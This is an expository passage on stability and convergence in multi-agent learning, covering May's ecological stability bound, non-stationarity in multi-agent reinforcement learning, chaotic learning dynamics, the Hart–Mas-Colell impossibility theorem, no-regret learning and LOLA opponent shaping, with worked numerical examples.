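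The search tries settings at random, so it works only if stable combinations are reasonably common. If positive and negative settings are equally likely, a single unit is stable half the time, since it is stable only when its feedback opposes the movement of the needle. Two units, which have four settings between them, are stable only a quarter of the time.

Ashby argued that a large system in which everything affects everything else would take far too long to settle this way. Any unit that changes its settings disturbs all the others, including those that had settled, so they must all have good settings at the same time. In a loosely joined system, a part that has found good settings can keep them while the rest keep searching.

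As an example, take 100 units that choose new settings every second and are right half the time:

- If all 100 must be right at once, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, or 4 × 10²² years.
- If they form 25 separate groups of four, and only the units within a group must be right at once, it takes about a minute.
- If all the units are independent, it takes about 8 seconds.

Battle's simulation of the machine in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* showed the same tendency. It took longer to reach equilibrium with more units, and less time with fewer connections between them. The example exaggerates the difficulty for most learning agents, which use information about past errors to decide what to change. But it explains why learning in parts can succeed where learning all at once fails, since an agent can keep what it has learned only if the other agents' changes don't make that learning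 useless.

### May's condition

In *Connectance of Large Dynamic (Cybernetic) Systems* (1970), Gardner and Ashby used a computer to generate random systems of 4, 7 and 10 components, each stable by itself, and varied the share of possible connections that were present. Systems with more connections were less likely to be stable, and the likelihood fell more sharply in larger systems. Gardner and Ashby suggested that a very large system would be stable up to a critical share of connections and suddenly become unstable beyond it.

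The ecologist Robert May found a formula for this critical point in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). May's model has S components, which in ecology are species, near an equilibrium:

dx/dt = (B − I)x

Here x lists how far each component is from its equilibrium value, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The −I term means that each component would return to equilibrium at rate 1 if left alone. Each entry of B describes how one component affects another. It is zero with probability 1 − C, and otherwise a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if

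σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. The reason is that the eigenvalues of B, which determine how fast disturbances grow or shrink, fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) around zero in the complex plane. Subtracting I moves the disc one unit to the left. If the radius is less than 1, every eigenvalue has a negative real part and every disturbance dies out.

The square root appears because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Each component receives about SC effects from others, and the sum of that many independent random numbers has a typical size of σ√(SC), not σSC. Quadrupling the number of components with the same C therefore halves how strong the connections can be. With S = 100 and C = 0.1, each component receives about ten effects, and σ must be below 0.32. With S = 400, each receives about 40, and σ must be below 0.16.

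A large system can be stable. If each of the 400 components still received only ten effects, C would be 0.025 and the limit would stay at 0.32. So stability depends more on the number and strength of each agent's connections than on the number of agents.

### What structure changes

May's result relies on the strong assumptions that every component has the same tendency to return to equilibrium and that the components' effects on one another are independent and average zero. The model also assumes that an equilibrium exists, responses are immediate, and disturbances are small enough for a linear approximation. Its network is arranged at random, which real networks rarely are.

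May gave an example of how arrangement affects stability. In Gardner and Ashby's model, systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible connections were almost never stable. But when the connections joined species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the systems were stable.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, studied systems in which the two effects within a pair are related, as when a predator benefits from its prey and the prey suffers from the predator. If two components affect each other with strengths a and b, the eigenvalues of the system are −1 ± √(ab). When a and b have opposite signs, the square root is imaginary, and the pair is stable however strong the effects are. When they have the same sign, the pair is unstable if ab exceeds 1.

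The same tendency holds in large networks. The table gives the highest σ at which these networks are stable according to Allesina and Tang's criteria, with C = 0.1 and normally distributed strengths.

| Effects within each connected pair | S = 100 | S = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as May assumed | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Opposite signs (predator and prey) | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Same sign, positive in some pairs and negative in others | 0.19 | 0.10 |
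| All positive (every species benefits those it is connected to) | 0.13 | 0.03 |

In the last row, none of the effects cancel, so the limit is inversely proportional to the number of components, as it was for the programs on the tank. Agents that imitate one another would belong in this row, since more activity by one leads to more activity by the others.

Realistic structure doesn't always make a network more stable. Allesina and Tang proved that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable when they have the structure of real food webs, or when most of the interactions are weak, although ecologists had often expected the opposite. Pointing out that nature is organised is therefore not enough to answer May. One has to know which connections exist and what signs they have, and nobody has measured this for most groups of AI agents.

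Eigenvalues can also fail to show that a disturbance grows as it passes down a line, as it did with the cars. Suppose 20 agents form a chain in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 1.2, and each returns to equilibrium at rate 1 if left alone. All the eigenvalues are −1, whatever the strength of the connections, so any brief disturbance eventually dies out. Yet a constant push that moves the first agent by 1 unit moves the last by 1.2¹⁹, or about 32 units. If the last agent also affects the first, the chain becomes a loop, and a return connection with a strength of just over 0.03 is enough to make the system unstable.

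## Why the environment seems to change when other agents learn

In most of the chains and networks so far, each agent kept responding to the others in the same way. When agents learn, their responses change, and so do the strengths of the connections between them. The same action can then have different consequences from one week to the next, as happened with the water tank when somebody retuned the second program. Researchers call this *non-stationarity* in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward in a shared environment.

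### An average over the other agents' policies

Suppose there are two agents, and P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when they take actions a₁ and a₂. This rule is fixed. An *independent learner* treats the other agent as part of the environment, so agent 1 can learn only how the state changes given its own action:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

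The sum averages over agent 2's possible actions, weighting each one by π₂(a₂ | s), the probability that agent 2's policy assigns to it. Agent 1's expected reward is an average with the same weights. Whenever agent 2 updates its policy, the weights change, and so do both averages.

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) derives these averages for any number of agents, including agents with memory and partial observations. For such agents, the averages also depend on what the other agents have observed and done so far, which depends on all the agents' policies.

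For example, suppose agent 1 must choose between two roads. The first carries no penalty if agent 1 has it to itself and a penalty of 10 if agent 2 takes it too. The second always carries a penalty of 5. If agent 2 takes the first road with probability 0.2, agent 1's expected penalty there is 2, so the first road is the better choice. If that probability rises to 0.8, the expected penalty rises to 8 and the second road becomes the better choice, although the roads and their rules have not changed.

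### What this breaks in Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. After each step, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, minus the old estimate. α is again the learning rate. In *independent Q-learning*, which Ming Tan studied in 1993, each agent makes this update on its own, with no entry for the other agents' actions.

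A single agent's estimates converge to the correct values if the environment's rules stay fixed, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The usual condition, given by Maisonhaute and colleagues, is that the rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth trial meets this condition and makes the estimate a plain average of all past results. This works well in a fixed environment, but after a change the estimate adjusts slowly because the average still includes the old results.

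The table shows agent 1's average cost estimate for the shared road. Choosing this road has no later consequences. After agent 1 has taken the road 100 times with agent 2's probability at 0.2, that probability jumps to 0.8, so the correct cost is now 8.

| Trips on the shared road since the change | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1/n | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
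| Constant learning rate of 0.1 | 2 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

With the shrinking rate, it takes 100 more trips before the second road looks as good as the shared one. With the constant rate, it takes seven. But with a constant rate, agent 1's estimate never settles. Even if agent 2 stops learning, chance keeps moving the estimate, here with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Keeping up with another learner requires a rate that doesn't shrink, which rules out the convergence guarantee. Agent 1's switch to the second road may also lead agent 2 to change again, and the two may eventually settle or keep cycling.

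### Experience that has gone out of date

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it on random samples from a *replay memory*, a store of past steps. Reusing old steps reduces the amount of new data needed and stabilises training. But for an independent learner, many stored steps reflect policies that the other agents no longer follow.

Suppose agent 1 has stored ten trips on the shared road from the time when agent 2's probability was 0.2. Two of them cost 10 and eight cost nothing, so their average is 2 when the correct figure is now 8. *Importance weighting* corrects this by multiplying each stored trip by the ratio of the new probability of agent 2's action to the old one. Trips with agent 2 on the road get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and trips without it get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average is then

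(2 × 4 × 10 + 8 × 0.25 × 0) / (2 × 4 + 8 × 0.25) = 80/10 = 8

The method requires the probability that agent 2's policy gave to its action when the trip was stored, and the probability it gives to that action now. A researcher who trains all the agents in one simulation has both, but agents that belong to different companies usually do not. The method also fails if agent 2 never took the road in the past, because then there are no stored trips to weight.

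With many agents, the weights vary widely. If each of five other agents is four times as likely as before to take its recorded action, the weight is 4⁵ = 1,024, and one stored step can outweigh all the rest. Capping the weights prevents this but introduces an error. With a cap of 2, the average in the example would be 6.7 instead of 8.

Foerster and colleagues tested replay with capped weights in the game StarCraft, where three or five soldiers, each controlled by its own agent, fought an equal number of opponents. It did only slightly better than unweighted replay, and did so only with networks that had no memory. As the agents explored less, most weights became very small, so only a few stored steps had much effect.

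Foerster and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added a *fingerprint* to each observation, consisting of the number of training rounds so far and the current rate of random exploration. The network could then learn different values for different stages of training. This greatly improved the networks without memory. Networks with memory gained less, probably because a series of random-looking moves already indicated that an episode came from early in training. But a fingerprint can only help if it tracks how the other agents' policies change, which is easy to arrange when they all train on one schedule.

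Replaying old experience without any correction still did better than training without replay in every case. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists compromises, such as storing only recent steps or having all agents train on steps from the same period.

### Rewards that another agent caused

When agent 1 loses 10 on the shared road, it lowers its estimate of that road's value, even though agent 2's presence caused the loss. If the agents share one team reward, even unrelated events can mislead them. Suppose agent 2 tries something that lowers the team reward by 20 just as agent 1 tries the second road. Agent 1 then lowers its estimate of the second road's value, and it may need many more trips before the error averages out.

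Another agent's exploration can also make a good joint plan look bad. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if they lift a heavy box together, an agent that tries to lift it alone loses 10, and carrying a small box always earns 2. If the partner helps with probability p, trying the heavy box earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.6. Early in training, both agents choose at random, so p is about 0.5 and each learns to prefer the small box. As each tries the heavy box less often, p falls further for the other.

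In 1998 Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier tested whether agents would do better if they observed one another's actions. Their *joint-action learners* kept a value for every combination of actions and weighted these values by how likely each of the partner's actions seemed. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) explains that these agents often did little better than independent learners because the weighted average is close to what an independent learner estimates. An agent that knows the heavy box earns 10 with help will still choose the small box if it expects no help.

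### Training with everyone's actions

The most common remedy for cooperating agents is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a *critic* estimates the value of the agents' actions from the full state and everyone's actions. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations, so the critic is not needed after training. On the shared road, such a critic learns that the penalty for taking the road is 10 when both agents take it and 0 when only agent 1 does. These values stay the same however often agent 2 takes the road.

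*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this as resolving non-stationarity during training, which is correct for the immediate reward and the next state. But the value of the next state depends on what the agents do afterwards, so the critic's estimates still go out of date as policies change. The method also requires access to every agent's observations and actions, and it does not protect against learners that join after training.

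Another problem is that the number of joint actions grows rapidly as agents are added. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten such agents have almost 10 million. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* that this growth makes centralized estimates less accurate and harder to compute.

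Atif and Atif's experiment shows how this can cancel the benefit. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and the agents on each team learned either independently or from one central table of joint actions. When each agent averaged the central table over its partner's possible actions, the central learners did significantly worse than the independent ones in 22 of 24 comparisons on a five-by-five grid and in all 24 on an eight-by-eight grid.

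When both predators instead took the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey 42% sooner in one setting on the small grid. On the large grid, the same rule slowed them by 6% to 15%. In 80% to 94% of cases there, the team had never tried the joint action rated best, compared with 14% to 27% on the small grid. The task may have favoured independent learners, because one predator could catch prey alone. Changing only how independent learners chose between equally rated actions also reversed which method seemed faster in four of six settings on the large grid.

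### Modelling the others and detecting change

An agent can also try to predict what the others will do and plan for that. If agent 1 can observe agent 2's actions, or infer them from their effects, it can estimate agent 2's current probability of taking the road and work out the expected cost directly. Lin and colleagues point out that these observations come from policies that have since changed, so the model lags behind. They add that if agent 2 also models agent 1, each has to predict what the other predicts, which can go on without end.

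Lin and colleagues write each agent's policy as readable program code, so that other agents don't have to guess it. A language model reads the other agent's code and revises its own agent's code to suit. This worked in several small coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. The method requires access to the other agent's code, which must stay fixed while the language model writes a response.

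Change-point detection needs the least information, since an agent can monitor its own rewards for signs of change. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested a detector that smooths the total reward per episode, measures how much it varies and compares recent values with earlier ones. After 20,000 episodes, they changed either the task's rewards or the colours of its landmarks.

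| Detector | Average delay in episodes | Average number of false alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and variation | 251–262 | 8–11 |
| Smoothing only | 52–104 | about 300 |
| Raw rewards | missed the change in two of three runs | almost none |

These changes were sudden. Another agent's learning often changes rewards gradually, and the best of these detectors produces only a weak signal for gradual changes. The agent also can't tell from an alarm what changed or how much of its experience is still useful.

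### Independent learners that do well

Despite all these problems, independent learning often works. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat as evidence that independent Q-learning does, though the survey's results predate the use of deep networks. The best-known evidence with deep networks comes from *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Each agent controlled one unit in a StarCraft battle and judged its actions only from its own observations. The table compares the median percentage of battles these agents won with the results another group reported for PPO with a central critic.

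| Map | Independent PPO | PPO with a central critic |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also added a central critic to their own program, and it did substantially worse on several hard maps, possibly because the full state contains much that is irrelevant to an agent's decision. Tan had found in 1993 that extra sensory information could interfere with learning, while sharing policies or experience generally helped. The StarCraft agents shared a policy in this way by using the same network weights, so they were not fully independent.

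PPO's small policy steps may explain part of the success. PPO uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratios stay within that range, agent 2 needs ten updates to raise its probability of taking the shared road from 0.2 to 0.8. Agent 1's expected cost then rises by at most 1 per update instead of by 6 all at once, so agent 1 has time to adjust its estimates. Duan and colleagues give a more general bound on how much other agents' total reward can change when a group changes its policies, and the bound grows with the size of the policy changes.

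In the StarCraft experiments, agents trained without clipping did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not fix this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping blocks occasional updates that would be disastrous.

Clipping is only an approximate limit. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) found that ratios could exceed 1.2 with a setting meant to keep changes within about 10%, and could reach 1.6 with a setting of 30%. The ratios grew as the agents trained for longer on the same data. A very tight setting made the steps too small to improve the policy. Small changes also compound across agents. If ten agents each make an action 20% more likely, the probability that all ten take it rises by a factor of about six.

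### What the benchmarks require

Success on a benchmark is weak evidence of hard coordination if the benchmark doesn't require it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents, with and without a central critic, on 37 popular cooperative tasks. Memory improved performance in only 16 of them, so in the other 21 an agent could do about as well by reacting only to its latest observation.

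The 12 tasks modelled on StarCraft were harder in that memory helped in all of them. But the agents' simultaneous actions depended on one another in only four, while in eight an agent's past behaviour helped to predict what another did next. This fits a suggestion by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that StarCraft battles let agents coordinate one after another instead of all at once. Coordinating is easier when an agent can observe what its partner has just done than when two agents must decide at the same moment to lift a heavy box. However, Tessera and colleagues measured what trained agents did, and a task might reward forms of coordination that none of them learned.

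When agents' interests only partly overlap, neither independent learning nor central training is consistently better. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) compared 16 learning algorithms in 20 simulated business relationships. The best independent learner earned 7.7% more than the best centrally trained method in tasks about trust and 11.8% more in tasks about collective action. Central training was 4.8% ahead in tasks where agents' payoffs depended on one another in a fixed way. In tasks about reciprocity, the difference was too small to be clear.

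The leading approach also changed with the reward in 11 of the 20 tasks. In a simulation of Apple's app store, independent learning outperformed central training by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. When the reward included the partner's payoff, central training was ahead by 1.7% or 3.5%, depending on how much the partner's payoff counted. A ranking from one benchmark may therefore not hold even for the same environment with a different reward.

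### When independence is enough

An agent can safely ignore another agent's learning if it never changes the first agent's best choice. Suppose the shared road costs 3, plus 1 if agent 2 also takes it, and the second road costs 5. As the probability that agent 2 takes the shared road rises from 0.2 to 0.8, that road's expected cost rises from 3.2 to 3.8, so it remains the better choice.

Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*. Each agent in their model observes only a signal from the environment and repeatedly updates its Q-values to match how often each signal occurs under the current policies. If there is an equilibrium in which every agent's best action is strictly better than its alternatives, the agents converge to it as long as their actions affect the environment weakly enough.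 The theorem doesn't give a threshold for how weak the effect must be in a given case. Its measure of coupling also counts each agent's influence on its own state, so the theorem may not apply to agents that barely affect one another but strongly influence their own states.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where agents, such as delivery vehicles, move without affecting one another but share a goal, such as reaching a set of destinations between them. They then need only one policy that can steer a single vehicle to any destination, and a central step that assigns destinations by expected travel cost. The cost of this plan is an upper bound on the best possible cost, and the two are equal if nothing in the model is random.

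In grid worlds, the method needed up to 480 times fewer interactions than PPO with a central critic to reach the same success rates. It worked with 128 agents, while the central-critic method failed with eight even after two billion interactions. On a map of southern Manhattan, a policy trained with 20 vehicles worked for fleets of 1 to 100 and cut travel times by 15% to 21% compared with a shortest-path rule. Pezzetti and colleagues also bound the loss when agents interact weakly. But the conditions that make the method work so well don't hold when vehicles slow one another down a lot, as the two agents on the shared road do.

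Agents can sometimes learn independently even when they are strongly coupled. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists convergence proofs for games between two agents with opposite interests, and for games that are close to having a *potential*. A potential is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own expected reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. In a team with one shared reward, that reward is a potential. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) extends such guarantees to cases where the agents' policies also change the rules of the environment. However, agents can converge on a poor outcome. If two agents have both settled on the small box, neither would gain by trying the heavy one alone.

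## Cycles, convergence and chaos among agents that learn from one another

The two agents that settled for the small box at least stopped changing. Other learners keep adjusting to one another, which can happen even if each controls only a single number.

Suppose agent 1 chooses x and tries to lower the product xy, while agent 2 chooses y and tries to raise it. Either number can be negative. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither agent can change the product alone. If both follow the gradient of the product and update at the same moment with step size η, then

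x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t), y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t)

When x is positive, agent 2 raises y. Once y is positive, agent 1 lowers x until it is negative, so agent 2 starts to lower y, and so on. Each step is an improvement given the other agent's current number, yet the pair circles the equilibrium and drifts away from it. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

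so it grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the agents start. With η = 0.1, the distance itself grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps.

| Step | 0 | 16 | 32 | 47 | 63 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −0.03 | −1.17 | −0.04 | 1.37 | −1.41 |
| y | 0 | 1.08 | −0.06 | −1.26 | −0.01 | −0.85 |
| Distance | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Distance if the agents take turns | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

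Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the agents need 1,000 steps to turn as far as in the table, and the distance grows by 5%. In continuous time, where dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, the distance stays constant and the agents circle forever. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) compares this motion to an ideal pendulum. A step of finite size follows the tangent of the circle, so it always ends slightly outside it.

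In the last row, agent 2 waits for agent 1's new x before it updates y. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, which keeps the agents on a closed curve for any η below 2. They still never reach the equilibrium at zero, but according to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the average of all their past positions approaches it in proportion to 1/t. The paper also shows that this average diverges when the agents update simultaneously.

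The predator and prey in Allesina and Tang's model also affected each other with opposite signs, but that pair was always stable because each species would return to its equilibrium value if left alone. Neither agent in the xy game has this tendency, and several of the remedies below work by adding it.

### Replicator dynamics and chaos

Most agents choose among actions instead of picking a number. A standard description of how their probabilities change is the *replicator dynamics*:

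dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay]

Here x_i is the probability that the first agent takes action i, y lists the second agent's probabilities, and A contains the first agent's payoffs. (Ay)_i is the average payoff of action i, and x·Ay is the first agent's average payoff over all its actions. An action therefore becomes more frequent if it does better than average, at a rate proportional to how often the agent already uses it. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) explains that simple reinforcement learning follows these equations in the limit of very small updates.

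In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ, so in equilibrium both show heads half the time. Let p and q be their probabilities of heads. Under replicator dynamics the product p(1−p)q(1−q) never changes, so the agents move along a closed loop. If they start at (p, q) = (0.8, 0.5), agent 2 first shifts towards tails, and they pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to the start.

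Rock-paper-scissors adds only one action per player, yet learning can become chaotic. Sato and colleagues simulated a version in which a tie gives one player a payoff of ε and the other −ε. With ε = 0, the ordinary game, all the paths were regular. For other values, they measured how fast paths from nearly identical starting points move apart. Of five starting points that differed only in how player 1 divided its probability between paper and scissors, three led to chaos with ε = 0.25 and four with ε = 0.5. In the most chaotic case, small differences doubled about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic starting points lie close together. With ε = 0.25, the path was chaotic when player 1 began with a 3% probability of playing paper and regular when it began with 4%.

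The chaos does not lower anyone's average payoff in this game, although payoffs at any given moment vary more than in equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes more harmful chaos among agents whose interests largely agree. They learn with fixed step sizes, keep failing to coordinate, and earn less on average than in equilibrium.

Chaos also appears in many other games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Farmer, 2011) generated two-player games at random and found that learning could end at a fixed point, in a cycle or in chaos. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended this to more players, each with many actions, and found that the range of learning parameters for which play settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. But random payoffs, like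 May's random networks, lack the structure of real environments, including any interests the players share.

The learning rule also affects whether agents reach an equilibrium. *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows that agents that gradually forget old experience can fall into cycles or chaos that attract them from many starting points. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023), occasional mistakes sometimes suppressed chaos and led the players to the equilibrium. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports that groups of people playing the game in a laboratory also cycled persistently.

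Sato and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic, because an opponent that can extrapolate a trend will exploit any regular cycle. Language models seem able to extrapolate trends. In a repeated game about contributions to a common fund, *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) found that a record of earlier rounds improved the models' play mainly when it contained a clear trend, which suggests that the models were extrapolating rather than working out what the other players believed.

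### The Hart–Mas-Colell theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of learning rules cannot avoid these problems. The rules in this class are *uncoupled*, meaning that the change in an agent's policy may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Uncoupled learners can still affect one another strongly through their actions, because the term describes only the information that the rule uses.

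The theorem is that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. It covers deterministic rules in continuous time under which policies change smoothly and the change depends only on the current policies. Convergence here also requires small disturbances of the equilibrium to die out exponentially. The result holds whether or not agents try to improve their payoffs.

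One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three agents in a circle. Each has two actions and gains by choosing differently from the next agent. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 0.5. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Change agent 3's payoffs slightly, so that the equilibrium moves to 0.51 for agent 1 and stays at 0.5 for the others. A convergent rule must leave all three agents at rest there.
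2. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule cannot use agent 3's. Agent 1 must therefore also stay at rest at 0.51 in the original game if the others are at 0.5.
3. The same holds for the other two agents. None of them moves back towards 0.5 when only its own probability is off.
4. The eigenvalues of the system at the equilibrium then add up to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts, as stability requires.

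As in the xy game, nothing pulls the agents towards the equilibrium. A rule that moved every agent straight towards it would require everyone's payoffs.

In a sequel, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in fixed actions wherever one exists. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), reviewing this work in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, report that some later rules get close to an equilibrium even when agents cannot observe one another's actions.

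However, the search can take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that for n agents with two actions each, any uncoupled rule can need exponentially many rounds in n even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium.

Whether agents that know everyone's payoffs could always converge is a separate question. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presented games in which any dynamics fail to converge to the set of Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) criticizes this example, partly because the games are degenerate. It points out that a rule that goes directly to one fixed equilibrium reaches it in every game, from every starting point. It argues that a more promising explanation for the failure to converge is that finding an equilibrium takes too much computation for any natural learning rule.

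### What does converge

Agents can meet a weaker standard than Nash equilibrium without knowing one another's payoffs. An agent's *regret* after T rounds is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single action, if the others had done exactly what they did:

max over a of (1/T) Σ [u(a, others' actions at t) − payoff received at t]

A *no-regret* learner keeps its average regret from staying above zero in the long run, whatever the others do. If every agent learns this way, the observed frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result follows almost directly from the two definitions.

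For example, suppose both agents now choose between the shared road, which is free for one agent but costs each of them 10 if both use it, and the second road, which always costs 5. If they take turns on the shared road, each has an average cost of 2.5. An agent that always used the shared road would meet the other half the time, for an average cost of 5, the same as always using the second road. Neither agent therefore has any regret, even though their individual policies may never settle.

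Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can also reach *correlated equilibria*, a stricter kind in which an agent doesn't gain by switching even when it knows which action it is about to take. They suggest, half in jest, a law of conservation that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way agents reach it.

Agents can also reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as potential games and games between two agents with opposite interests. In these games, an agent's own payoffs contain information about the other's, so ignoring the other's payoffs loses less information. In a potential game, whenever an agent changes its action to improve its own payoff, it raises a quantity that is the same for all agents. If the agents have finitely many actions and take turns improving, this quantity cannot keep rising, so they must eventually stop at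 a Nash equilibrium.

Simultaneous moves can still prevent this. The game with the two roads has a potential, but if both agents start on the shared road and always switch to whatever would have been best, they will move together to the second road and back again forever. The cycle ends if each agent stays put half the times it would otherwise switch, because eventually only one of them moves, and then neither has a reason to change. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite a general result of this kind for potential games, where this tendency to stay put is called inertia.

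*Optimistic* updates add the missing pull by extrapolating the latest change in the gradient. Each agent replaces the current gradient g(t) with 2g(t) − g(t−1). In the xy game with η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium then falls to about 0.61 times its initial value in 100 steps, whereas without the extrapolation it grows to 1.64 times. Control engineers call the added part, g(t) − g(t−1), a derivative term. Related rules in continuous time can converge to a given equilibrium from nearby, but no single rule works in every game, so the theorem still applies to them.

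Agents can also learn at very different speeds. If the fast learner settles on its best response before the slow one has moved much, the slow learner effectively faces a fixed environment. Different speeds alone don't guarantee convergence, though. In the xy game with step sizes η₁ and η₂, the distance from equilibrium still grows by an average factor of √(1 + η₁η₂) per step, because the fast agent has no best response to settle on and would raise y forever while x is positive. If agent 2 incurs a penalty of y²/2, its best response becomes y = x. When agent 2 learns much faster, agent 1 then takes steps of about −η₁x, which move x towards zero.

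### Anticipating the other's learning

Regret leaves out how the other agent would have responded to different behaviour. This matters in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In one version, each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. With the other agent's actions held fixed, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. An agent that cooperates in a fraction c of rounds therefore has an average regret of exactly c per round, so no-regret learners must almost stop cooperating. Both end up with about −2 per round when they could have had −1.

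Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, called LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be the two agents' expected total rewards, which depend on the parameters of both policies. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to raise V¹ at the current θ². A LOLA agent assumes that the other will next take an ordinary learning step, Δθ² = η∇₂V², and tries to raise its own reward after that step. For small steps,

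V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The important point is that Δθ² itself depends on θ¹. Differentiating with respect to θ¹, and treating ∇₂V¹ as fixed, gives the usual gradient ∇₁V¹ plus an extra term:

η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first factor describes which changes in the other agent's policy would benefit agent 1. The second describes how agent 1's policy changes the direction of the other agent's learning. Steering another agent's learning in this way is called *opponent shaping*.

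In the xy game, V¹ = −xy and V² = xy, so the extra term is −ηx for agent 1 and −ηy for agent 2, and both terms pull towards zero. If each agent uses a step size of 0.1 and expects the other to do the same, the distance falls to about 0.61 in 100 steps, almost exactly as it does with optimistic updates.

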